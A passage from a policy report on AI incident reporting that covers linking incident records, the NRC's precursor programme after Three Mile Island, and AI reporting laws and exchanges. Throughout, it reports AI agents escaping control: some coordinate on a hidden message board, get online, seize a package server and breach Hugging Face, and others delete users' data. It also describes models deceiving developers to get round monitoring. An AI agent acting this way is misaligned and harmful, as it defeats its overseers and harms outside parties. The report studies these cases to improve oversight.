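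Discarding pairs more than 45 days apart also changes the calculation, a problem that Murray's paper addresses. The remaining pairs are more likely to match, but two unrelated records among them are also more likely to fall in the same week. If the chance of unrelated records falling in the same week rose from 5% to 15%, the ratio for a same-week pair would fall from 18 to 6. An analyst who kept the old ratio would count the closeness of the dates twice.

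*Whose Risks Count?* used a language model's judgement in place of such a calculation. This avoids estimating dozens of probabilities from patchy records, and a model can use details that don't fit into a field. But it is harder to tell what "unsure" means, since one run might reject a pair with a 40% chance of matching while another accepts it. The study's procedure also has no category for possible links, so after voting, a doubtful pair looks the same as an obviously unrelated one.

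### Why a good count can hide precursors

The best threshold for joining two records depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false merge has loss F and a missed link has loss M, joining the records has a lower expected loss when the probability of a match exceeds F / (F + M). Someone counting incidents might consider a false merge four times as bad as a duplicate, which gives a threshold of 80%. If someone is looking for warnings, missing a link might be nine times as bad as following up a false one, so the threshold would be 10%. A pair with a 20% chance of matching would therefore stay separate in the incident count but deserve a closer look in the search for warnings.

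These figures are invented. Lowering the threshold would not be enough on its own, because finding duplicate reports of one event is a different task from finding separate events that are related. A pair of reports with a 20% chance of describing one event has an 80% chance of describing two. Learning that the same model version failed twice in one week could be more useful to an engineer than finding a duplicate, but a procedure that only removes duplicates would not record the connection.

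Suppose all four records from the earlier customer-service agent case were public, and *Whose Risks Count?* processed them as it does AIM's entries. The screening step would discard the vendor's log of 3 March because no data was lost. The hotel's ticket, the retailer's report and the news entry would all fall within 42 days of each other. If their wording was similar enough, the model should join the last two and keep the hotel's ticket apart as a separate occurrence of the same kind.

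This would give the right count of two harmful incidents, but nothing in the list would connect the hotel with the retailer, and the first warning would be missing. Even if the March log had passed the screen, the 45-day limit would have ruled out linking it directly to the retailer's loss, which came 78 days later.

OpenAI's history has the same problem. Its agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, 46 days before other agents began the breach on 11 July. Records with those dates would not be compared under the 45-day rule because they are one day too far apart. The agents' first failed attempt to get online, on 8 May, was 64 days before the breach and did no known harm.

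The harm screen removes hazards, which made up about 37% of AIM's entries (5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents) when Mengesha and colleagues checked it in 2026. Not all hazards are precursors, and many may describe general fears or flaws that never caused trouble, but a search that excludes them all will miss the ones that are precursors.

*Scheming in the wild* groups records more loosely. The researchers first used TF-IDF to group 895 social-media posts by similarity, which left 809 clusters. To catch reports that described the same event in different words, they then looked for clusters that named the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and deleting data. Indexing the clusters this way meant they didn't have to check every one of the roughly 327,000 pairs.

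Two clusters were merged if their posts spanned no more than 60 days and had an average similarity of at least 0.15, which reduced the total to 690 clusters. One final cluster contained 112 posts, all about an AI agent deleting the same person's emails, so merging helped prevent overcounting.

But the procedure also merged six separate cases in which Claude deleted users' data. The first post was from 27 December and the last from 4 March, 67 days later. The 60-day limit applied to each pair of clusters but not to the final group, so the software could link December to February and February to March. A review of every group with at least three posts caught this mistake and split the six cases. The compilers call the review manual, although they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

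The six-case group was plainly an error for counting incidents, but it would have been a good lead in a precursor search. In one case, Claude deleted user accounts without asking for confirmation. In another, a script removed about ten times as many bookmarks as intended. In a third, the agent deleted a downloads folder without first checking the shortcuts involved. These could be unrelated bugs or signs that the agent needed a firmer check before it deleted anything. An engineer would have to examine the logs to find out, but would know which six cases to start with.

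The same review split five posts about the coding platform Replit into five incidents, which this time was probably too many. According to the compilers' own descriptions, two posts concern the deletion of the same production database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several AI agents. Splitting them removed a false merge but seems to have created two missed links.

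Such duplicates can mislead a precursor search as well as a count. Two records of one wiped codebase will list the same product and fault, so they look like strong evidence that the fault happened twice. A late article that AIM has filed separately can have the same effect. Keeping records apart when in doubt avoids merging distinct incidents but can make one incident look like two, so anyone looking for repeated failures needs to check that the records cover separate events.

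### What a precursor search would change

The safest approach is to first merge records of the same event, using strict rules like those in *Whose Risks Count?*, and then search for connections between the resulting events using looser rules. The second step would store each connection as a link without merging anything, so a mistaken link would waste someone's time but wouldn't erase an incident.

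The second search would need to keep hazards and near misses and look back much further than 45 days. A year might be a reasonable start, since Anthropic took more than six months to find one of its own incidents. The search should also include pairs that differ in developer or severity. For example, the grouping rules in *Whose Risks Count?* would separate the two Chicago robot crashes because they involved different companies.

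The fields would also need new weights. In the worked example, a difference in harm type multiplied the odds of a match by 0.375. It should count for much less when looking for a shared cause, because the same fault can do little damage in one incident and a great deal in another. If 60% of pairs with a shared cause differed in harm type, compared with 80% of unrelated pairs, the multiplier would be 0.75. Agreement on the mechanism of the failure should count for more, and agreement on the week for very little.

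These ratios would be difficult to estimate. A same-event search can be trained on thousands of reports that AIID's editors have already matched, but there is no comparable collection of incident pairs with a confirmed shared cause. AIID's variants come closest, but they would be a biased sample because editors accept only events with similar harms as variants.

Looser rules would also produce many more candidate pairs. If the 9,001 incidents were spread evenly over the period, about 930,000 pairs would fall within 45 days of each other. A one-year limit would raise this to about 7.2 million, and adding the 5,312 hazards would raise it to about 18 million. If a language model wrongly connected one pair in 1,000, false links would rise from about 930 to 18,000. A text filter would remove most of these pairs before they reached the model, but a filter loose enough to connect "deleted" with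 "wiped" would let more through.

Applying the looser rules within the original procedure would turn many of these errors into false merges. The risk is greater in longer chains, as the six Claude cases show, because each new record can bring in others that have little to do with the first.

People could not review 18,000 links individually, so they would need to rank them. They could start with pairs of records that agree on a specific version and mechanism, especially if the later event was more serious. They could keep the remaining doubtful pairs on file as "possible links", a category from Fellegi and Sunter, until new evidence raised or lowered the odds of a link.

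The public databases are poorly suited to this ranking. The OECD's examples of AIM's automatic labels include the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the country, but not the cause or the model version. Common reporting fields would help if someone filled them in after the cause was known. Until then, anyone searching the three databases for shared causes will mostly have to infer mechanisms from news summaries.

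## How nuclear regulators learned to score precursors after Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers also have more warnings than they can investigate, and they rank them by calculating how likely each event was to lead to reactor core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do this in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. The accident closely resembled an event at another plant 18 months earlier, and several people had understood the danger in time.

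### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut the flow of water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened nine times to release it and then stuck open, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Cooling water escaped through the valve, but it surged past a gauge on the way, so the water level appeared to rise. The operators concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, before it did any damage.

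On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The water level again appeared to rise, and the operators again cut back the emergency cooling. This reactor was close to full power. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, and part of the core melted.

Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, wrote to colleagues that the company might not be giving its customers enough guidance on emergency cooling. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned in a memo that at full power the Davis-Besse event could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed new instructions for operators. Colleagues worried that his instructions might cause a different problem, and they had not settled the matter when the accident happened.

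The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions. An NRC official had pointed out the risk of operator error in January 1978, and an engineer at another utility had analysed the misleading water level, but nobody alerted the companies that ran the plants.

The commission found that at least four people outside Davis-Besse had recognised the danger, but none of their organisations passed the warning on to the operators who needed it. This contradicts the simpler account in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), in which managers at Davis-Besse learned from the event but told nobody outside the plant. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem in 2026, when one team saw the agents' message board in May but the leaders who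 restarted testing in July did not know it mattered.

### How the NRC scores an event

The idea of scoring precursors is slightly older than the accident. In 1975 a government study estimated the risk of reactor accidents by breaking them into sequences of smaller failures. Three years later a review committee recommended that the NRC use the same method to analyse real precursors as they appeared. After Three Mile Island, a second inquiry called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry. Pooling reports this way can reveal patterns that a single company would dismiss as isolated events, as Tamuz (2004) observes of aviation in *Understanding Accident Precursors*.

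The resulting Accident Sequence Precursor programme works in five steps:

1. Plants must send the NRC a report on certain kinds of failure, even if no harm followed.
2. Idaho National Laboratory checks each report against a list of warning signs, such as the loss of outside electricity or of a safety system. About 85% of reports go no further.
3. An NRC analyst reviews the rest, often using simple worst-case assumptions to rule out events that posed little risk.
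4. For the remaining events, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant, enters what failed, and calculates the chance of core damage. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found another way to cool the reactor.
5. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

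The model in the fourth step starts with an event that disturbs the plant, such as a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Each path through the branches ends either safely or in core damage. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get that path's probability, then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power and has three barriers against core damage. One barrier has failed. The other two worked on the day, but the model gives them failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05. If those failures are independent, the chance of core damage was:

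0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

With the first barrier lost, the chance of core damage after the power cut was 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. The calculation treats that barrier's failure as certain and uses the usual failure rates for the barriers that worked. If the first barrier normally fails 2% of the time, the chance of core damage after an ordinary power cut is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 100,000. Losing that barrier therefore made the power cut 50 times as dangerous, even though nobody was hurt.

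According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, an event is generally a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and a "significant" one at one in 1,000. The invented event would be important but not significant.

The threshold is higher for some events that disturb a plant, because the NRC wants to exclude routine shutdowns. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused an automatic shutdown and cut off part of the outside power supply. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for such events, so it did not count as a precursor.

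A second calculation covers equipment that was broken when nothing required it. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test and had probably been broken since the previous one. If the plant's annual risk of core damage is normally one in 100,000 but one in 10,000 without the generator, the month added (0.0001 − 0.00001) / 12, or 7.5 in a million, to the risk, so the broken generator counts as a precursor. If it had been broken for only two days, it would have added about 0.5 in a million and would not have counted.

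A screen for actual harm would discard events like these, just as it discarded the vendor's log in the invented case of the customer-service agent. Analysts using the NRC's method would instead estimate how often an engineer happens to be watching.

### Linking faults that overlap

Unlike the AI databases, the programme also links records when two pieces of equipment were out of action at the same time for unrelated reasons. The NRC calls this a "windowed event". In one of its examples, a pump failed a test and was found to have been unusable for three months. A pump in another safety system had also been unusable for three months, and the two periods overlapped by six weeks. The plant was therefore without two of its protections for six weeks, although neither fault caused the other and they may have had no common cause.

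Analysts find most of these overlaps by searching the plant's other event reports, going back a year at most. They can miss some, because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one pump or generator when a backup is available. They learn of some of these failures from inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional staff.

The NRC's most recent significant precursor combined several such faults. In 2002 inspectors found that leaking coolant had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. The analysis also included two weaknesses discovered on different dates: debris might have clogged the emergency water supply, and the pumps that depended on it might have deteriorated. The combined score was six in 1,000.

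A similar search would be useful for AI. If a company's monitoring tool was down in the same week that its sandboxes had an open internet connection, the two faults might have unrelated causes and be recorded in tickets in different queues. A search for shared causes would not connect them, so someone would have to search by date and by the system each fault left exposed.

### What the programme has found

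The NRC's list of significant precursors includes events from before 1979, which its analysts scored in retrospect. They have become much rarer.

| Period | Significant precursors |
|---|---|
| 1977–1979, excluding the Three Mile Island accident | 21 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 |
| 2010–2024 | 0 |

The fall is too large to be chance, but it can't all be attributed to the programme. Plants also changed their equipment, training and procedures after Three Mile Island, and the NRC has no comparison group of plants that never received the analyses.

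At least one later event was handled the way Three Mile Island should have been. In February 1980, a relief valve opened and stayed open at the Crystal River plant in Florida while about 70% of one set of instruments was dead or inaccurate. The operator kept the emergency cooling on because there was too little reliable information to justify stopping it. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the core was not damaged.

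Listing every plant's events together also shows which plants appear repeatedly. Seven of the 37 significant precursors since 1977 happened at Davis-Besse, even though the industry has dozens of reactors. The seven events had various causes, from a maintenance error to a corroded vessel, so a search for one recurring fault would have missed the pattern.

The scores do not show which event most resembles the next accident. Of the 15 significant precursors in 1977 and 1978, 11 scored higher than the Davis-Besse event of September 1977, which barely reached the one-in-1,000 threshold. One of the 11 happened at Three Mile Island itself in April 1978, when steam valves failed to close properly for about four minutes. It scored six times as high as the Davis-Besse event, but the water level fell instead of appearing to rise, so operators would not have learned from it to distrust the gauge. A score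 can bring an event to engineers' attention, but they still have to work out its lesson, as Dunn did for Davis-Besse by asking what operators would do at full power.

Recent precursors are mostly minor. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports in 2024, of which 141 dropped out at the first screening. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection of a failed generator at Waterford, for which the plant had filed no event report, so compulsory reporting missed one of the year's ten precursors.

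The programme recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Anyone tracking only the number of precursors would barely notice the difference between a year with one of those two events and a year without.

Hunter finds no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors, and takes this as evidence that safety management and oversight are working. That evidence is weakened by the small numbers, because with about seven precursors a year, even a substantial rise could look like chance. Failures of emergency generators deserve more attention than the statistics suggest. They produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, equalling the previous record. Some of these were counted twice, because the NRC scores each reactor separately. For example,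 one faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counts as two precursors because it served two reactors.

### Where the scores can go wrong

Analysts can use a model to score only the kinds of accidents it includes. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC scores that event at 0.4, hundreds of times its threshold for a significant precursor. Yet most of its plant models still do not include fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks from other studies, some from the 1990s. The NRC added earthquakes to all its models only in 2017, and high winds by 2020.

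Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when failures are not independent. In 1975, resin beads leaked into the water supply at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin and clogged the strainers of all its emergency feedwater pumps. If three pumps each fail 1% of the time, a model that assumes independence gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all, but dirty water can stop all three at once. In the invented power cut, if the second remaining barrier fails half the time when the first one does, the chance of core damage is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is ten times the earlier answer and enough to make the event significant.

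Collecting precursors is also one of the best ways to find such mistakes. The National Academy of Engineering points out that if two systems fail together more often than the model predicts, their failures are probably connected. The NRC uses its analyses to correct the models, so finding an error in one event's score can make the next score more accurate.

The analysis is slow. In its report for 2023, the NRC provisionally counted a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee as two precursors. It then decided that the plant's management was not at fault, so its analysts had to do a separate calculation, which confirmed both precursors only in time for the following year's report. The NRC can't wait that long to decide how closely to inspect a plant, so it makes a rougher estimate within days of an event.

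The programme has become much faster in recent years, so an analyst may now finish analysing one fault before the plant reports a second that overlapped with it. The NRC does not redo the finished analysis, but it looks for the overlap if the second fault is serious enough to qualify for its own review.

### Which of these conditions AI has

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, published by Wei and Heim in November 2025, compares nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Eight of them have reporting systems besides independent databases. AI depends heavily on such databases, which have little support from companies or governments.

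They also find that it helps to collect reports on the same event from several sources. Most American reports of aircraft hitting wildlife come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% that duplicate reports from elsewhere. An AI database that simply deleted duplicates would lose this kind of detail.

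Wei and Heim say that reporting systems usually serve either to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible, because fear of punishment discourages candour. The NRC partly avoids this conflict. It is a regulator and requires reports, but its precursor analysts consider everything that went wrong, whether or not the plant was to blame. In 1998 the agency's commissioners insisted that this work stay independent of licensing. About half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from the programme's own analyses rather than from inspection findings against a plant.

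Reporting of AI incidents is only partly compulsory. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. In the industries they studied, reporting is generally mandatory for severe harm but tends to be voluntary for near misses. A rule closer to the NRC's would require developers to report a sandbox failure even if no agent had escaped. Wei and Heim think it is unclear whether aviation's voluntary, confidential reporting system would work for AI.

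The NRC could apply one plant's lesson to another because many reactors have similar designs. AI systems are more alike than reactors in one respect, because thousands of customers may use the same model. A fault that one customer finds probably affects others. But customers give the model different tools and safeguards, and developers replace models within months, while a reactor runs for decades. A developer may have withdrawn a model by the time someone links several incidents involving it.

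The NRC also knows how long each reactor has run, so it can turn its precursor counts into rates, whereas AI developers seldom publish comparable usage figures.

The largest gap is the lack of an agreed model of how AI accidents unfold. Wei and Heim note that the field has no consensus on how to classify or investigate incidents, and a probability model would need agreement on both. The model would also have to cover security, which the NRC's programme leaves out. The Hugging Face breach, for example, was both a security incident and a failure to control an AI system.

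Even with such a model, the probabilities would be less stable than those for pumps and valves, because AI agents can look for another way past a barrier after someone repairs it. OpenAI's agents, for example, found a new flaw in the package server after the company had fixed the old one. Agents can also try many times. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting past a barrier on each attempt and makes 100 independent attempts, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A barrier that looks strong in a single test may therefore be weak against a model that keeps trying.

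AI developers can return a model to an earlier point in an incident and run it again, which nuclear engineers can't do with a reactor after a valve sticks. Anthropic's simulated tests of Mythos 5 showed how often it took a severely harmful action. That rate is a conditional probability like the ones the NRC calculates, but measured directly. It applies only to that model and that exercise.

Without a full set of such measurements, a developer could use a rougher test that the National Academy of Engineering mentions, in which an event counts as a precursor if one safety system fails completely or at least two fail in part. In late May 2026, OpenAI's internal team saw agents that were both online and in contact with each other. This would have met the test six weeks before the breach, without anyone estimating a probability.

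## Reporting laws and shared exchanges for near misses

By late May 2026, OpenAI's agents had got past two barriers, and no AI law clearly required the company to tell anyone. Current laws mostly require a report only after someone has suffered serious harm, which is too late for anyone collecting precursors. In August, technology companies proposed a voluntary exchange that would also accept near misses, and in October three US agencies published voluntary guidelines that encourage developers to report them.

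### What developers must report, and how fast

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems must report any "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

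Article 55 of the Act covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code sets the same fixed deadlines as those for high-risk systems, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

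California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
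- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act replaces its earlier thresholds with California's definition, but gives developers much less time to report. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must report within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as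 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who can read internal logs might find precursors that the developer had no duty to report.

| Law | Who receives reports | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or later |
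| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

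These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't speed up discovery. Even New York's 72-hour limit would not have prevented most of the delay over the Philadelphia police tip.

### What the thresholds leave out

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (18 September 2026). The definition makes the decision easy to understand. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents did get past OpenAI's controls, but a regulator would also have had to find that they deceived the company and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

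OpenAI notified EU authorities, but it is unclear whether the Act required this. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the breach. Another developer in the same position could reasonably decide not to report.

If the breach was a doubtful case, the earlier events were even less likely to qualify. The agents that left notes for one another in May had hurt nobody. When agents took control of the package server in June and July, the immediate victim was OpenAI. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in either law that doesn't require confirmed harm, SB 53's clause on deception, although they note that the EU's category for fundamental rights is a partial exception.

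Both laws also assess incidents one at a time, whereas the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to add up computer incidents that share a root cause. One of its thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. Suppose a faulty update causes three outages at a bank, each affecting a different 40,000 clients. None of the outages would reach that threshold alone, but together they affect 120,000 clients. An AI developer whose model makes three small escapes from the same sandbox has no equivalent duty to count them together.

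Gomez and colleagues designed eight tests that would do this for AI. One test checks whether an incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period. If it does, an analyst assesses the whole group. Another checks for near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems or countries. They tried the tests on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for international escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded.

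The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves classed as a near miss, and a case in which someone had failed to pass on a credible warning. Adding a near-miss category therefore does not guarantee that the right near misses will be kept. Which cases are kept also depends on the severity scale. Gomez and colleagues say that grouping millions of non-consensual deepfake images allowed the tests to detect severe harm, but also found that the case did not reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm.

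### Whether regulators can compare their files

SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not require it to. The list does not include foreign regulators. The office must also accept reports from the public, so it could hold both a victim's account and a developer's account of the same breach. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary, but this will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, which would be little help to anyone trying to match individual records.

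The EU's arrangements bring more of the reports together. National authorities must pass reports of serious incidents to the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, so reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models should reach the same institution. But the AI Act doesn't require anyone there to search the two sets for shared causes or compare them with California's reports.

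Agents can easily harm someone in another country, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal showed. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A report filed in California would not have helped unless someone chose to forward it to Australia.

Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for when a country should involve other countries in an AI incident. They draw on the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. The AI equivalents would be a model that helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control of a model. Any of these would trigger escalation before anyone had confirmed harm. Other incidents would be escalated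 only if the harm was severe and one country could not contain its spread alone.

The OpenAI agents' takeover of the package server might have counted as a loss of control, though the company could have argued that its staff were still able to shut the server down, as they did on 5 July. Anyone who writes a rule on reporting loss of control will need to say whether control means being able to stop agents or knowing what they are doing.

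### What GovAI recommends

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues for seven changes to state and EU rules. Two of them would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These would close the main gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposed, because all the known precursors occurred inside OpenAI and most caused no confirmed harm.

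To improve the evidence, GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Better tracing would have helped the Philadelphia police and Transluce, who could not always tell whose agents they were dealing with.

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. To encourage early and candid reports, regulators would test "safe harbours", which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose.

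Regulators might reasonably worry about the number of reports. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes. If a regulator received 20,000 reports and spent one hour on each, the work would occupy about 11 people for a year. A small agency could easily miss important reports, especially if developers filed everything to protect themselves.

The kind of report should depend on how serious the event is. Developers could file an individual report when one safeguard fails completely or several fail in part, and send counts of milder cases every few months. Regulators could then screen the individual reports quickly before studying any in detail, as the nuclear programme does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also discusses combining compulsory reports above a threshold with a voluntary channel for the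 rest. A voluntary channel would avoid overwhelming regulators with compulsory filings, but companies would decide which warnings to share.

Preserving evidence is also a burden. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people already have to check large volumes of alerts, and that logs containing users' data raise privacy concerns. Keeping every version of a model produced during training would also take a lot of storage. A narrower rule could require developers to keep agents' transcripts and network logs for a fixed period, and to preserve model versions only after an incident. A month or two would be too short, because developers may need to reconstruct much older incidents, as Anthropic did.

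The legal risk of a candid account is harder to deal with. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that regulators, prosecutors and plaintiffs could all use such an account. Protection from liability would encourage companies to write candidly, but could deprive victims of a way to obtain compensation. A pilot program could start with a narrower rule that keeps the report out of court but leaves the underlying logs available to victims.

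IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes another incentive, a deposit that developers pay before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. This would not affect victims' rights, but someone would have to judge whether developers acted in good faith, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might not care about losing the deposit.

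### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for controls that keep failing, and publish recommendations, with tests and detection rules where appropriate.

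Members would have to report when an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule that the duty to report applies even if the model believed it was in a simulation. That rule would cover the Anthropic model that published a malicious package while describing its surroundings as simulated.

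A member would have several deadlines after an incident:

- Notify affected organisations as soon as possible.
- Tell customers within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of their data, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.
- Send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days.
- Publish preliminary findings within 30 days, where legal, security and investigative limits allow.
- Describe the repairs within 90 days.

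OpenAI's responders discovered on Sunday, 5 July that agents had taken control of the package server. If the draft had applied and the event had counted as a reportable near miss, OpenAI's report would have been due on 9 July. That was two days after the company restarted its tests and two days before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, so even a fast analyst would have had little time to act. The four-day deadline is better suited to finding patterns over months than to stopping an attack already under way.

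SAFE's analysts would see the confidential reports, and affected organisations would receive notices. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers". The public would get the preliminary findings and SAFE's general recommendations. The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or part of the industry should control the exchange.

The drafters took their model from aviation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts voluntary reports of unsafe events from pilots and others. Reports go to NASA, not to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* identifies three features that encourage honest reporting: an independent body holds the reports, it removes names before adding each report to the database, and people who file qualifying reports can avoid penalties.

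SAFE's draft has no legal protection of this kind. It leaves regulators and affected parties with their existing rights, so a company's confidential report might later be used as evidence against it. An NVIDIA executive told Axios that there was very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. Companies defending themselves against agents may want to share, but a company whose own agents caused the damage has more to lose by doing so.

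Another NVIDIA executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can capture everything the agent does. Accident investigators use a flight recorder to establish what happened on a particular aircraft, whereas NASA's reporting system mostly collects people's accounts of less serious events and removes their identities. SAFE would combine the two by asking companies for prompts, records of agents' actions, permissions and credentials. Those details would make its files much more useful for finding causes, but would also put the companies that supply them at much greater risk.

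Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Their absence is a serious weakness because if SAFE had existed in July with the same members, Hugging Face could have filed its side of the breach, but there would have been no OpenAI report to match it with. In September, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, not a working exchange.

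The large developers have a separate agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It covers exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that how members used the agreement was unclear. An agent's attempt to escape a sandbox might fit those categories, but outsiders can't tell whether members share reports of such attempts.

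### Federal guidelines and the White House's reporting process

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

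These definitions fit precursors much better than the laws do, because a control incident does not require an outside victim. The table applies the rules to three events in OpenAI's history, as though they had all existed at the time. Apart from the two entries about officials and EU notification, the answers are judgements based on the published definitions.

| Event | California and New York laws | EU AI Act | SAFE draft | Federal practices |
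|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use a message board and reach the internet, May | No | Unlikely | Perhaps, as a near miss | Probably |
| Agents take control of the package server, June–July | No | Unclear | Perhaps, as a near miss | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July | No, according to California officials | OpenAI notified authorities | Yes | Yes |

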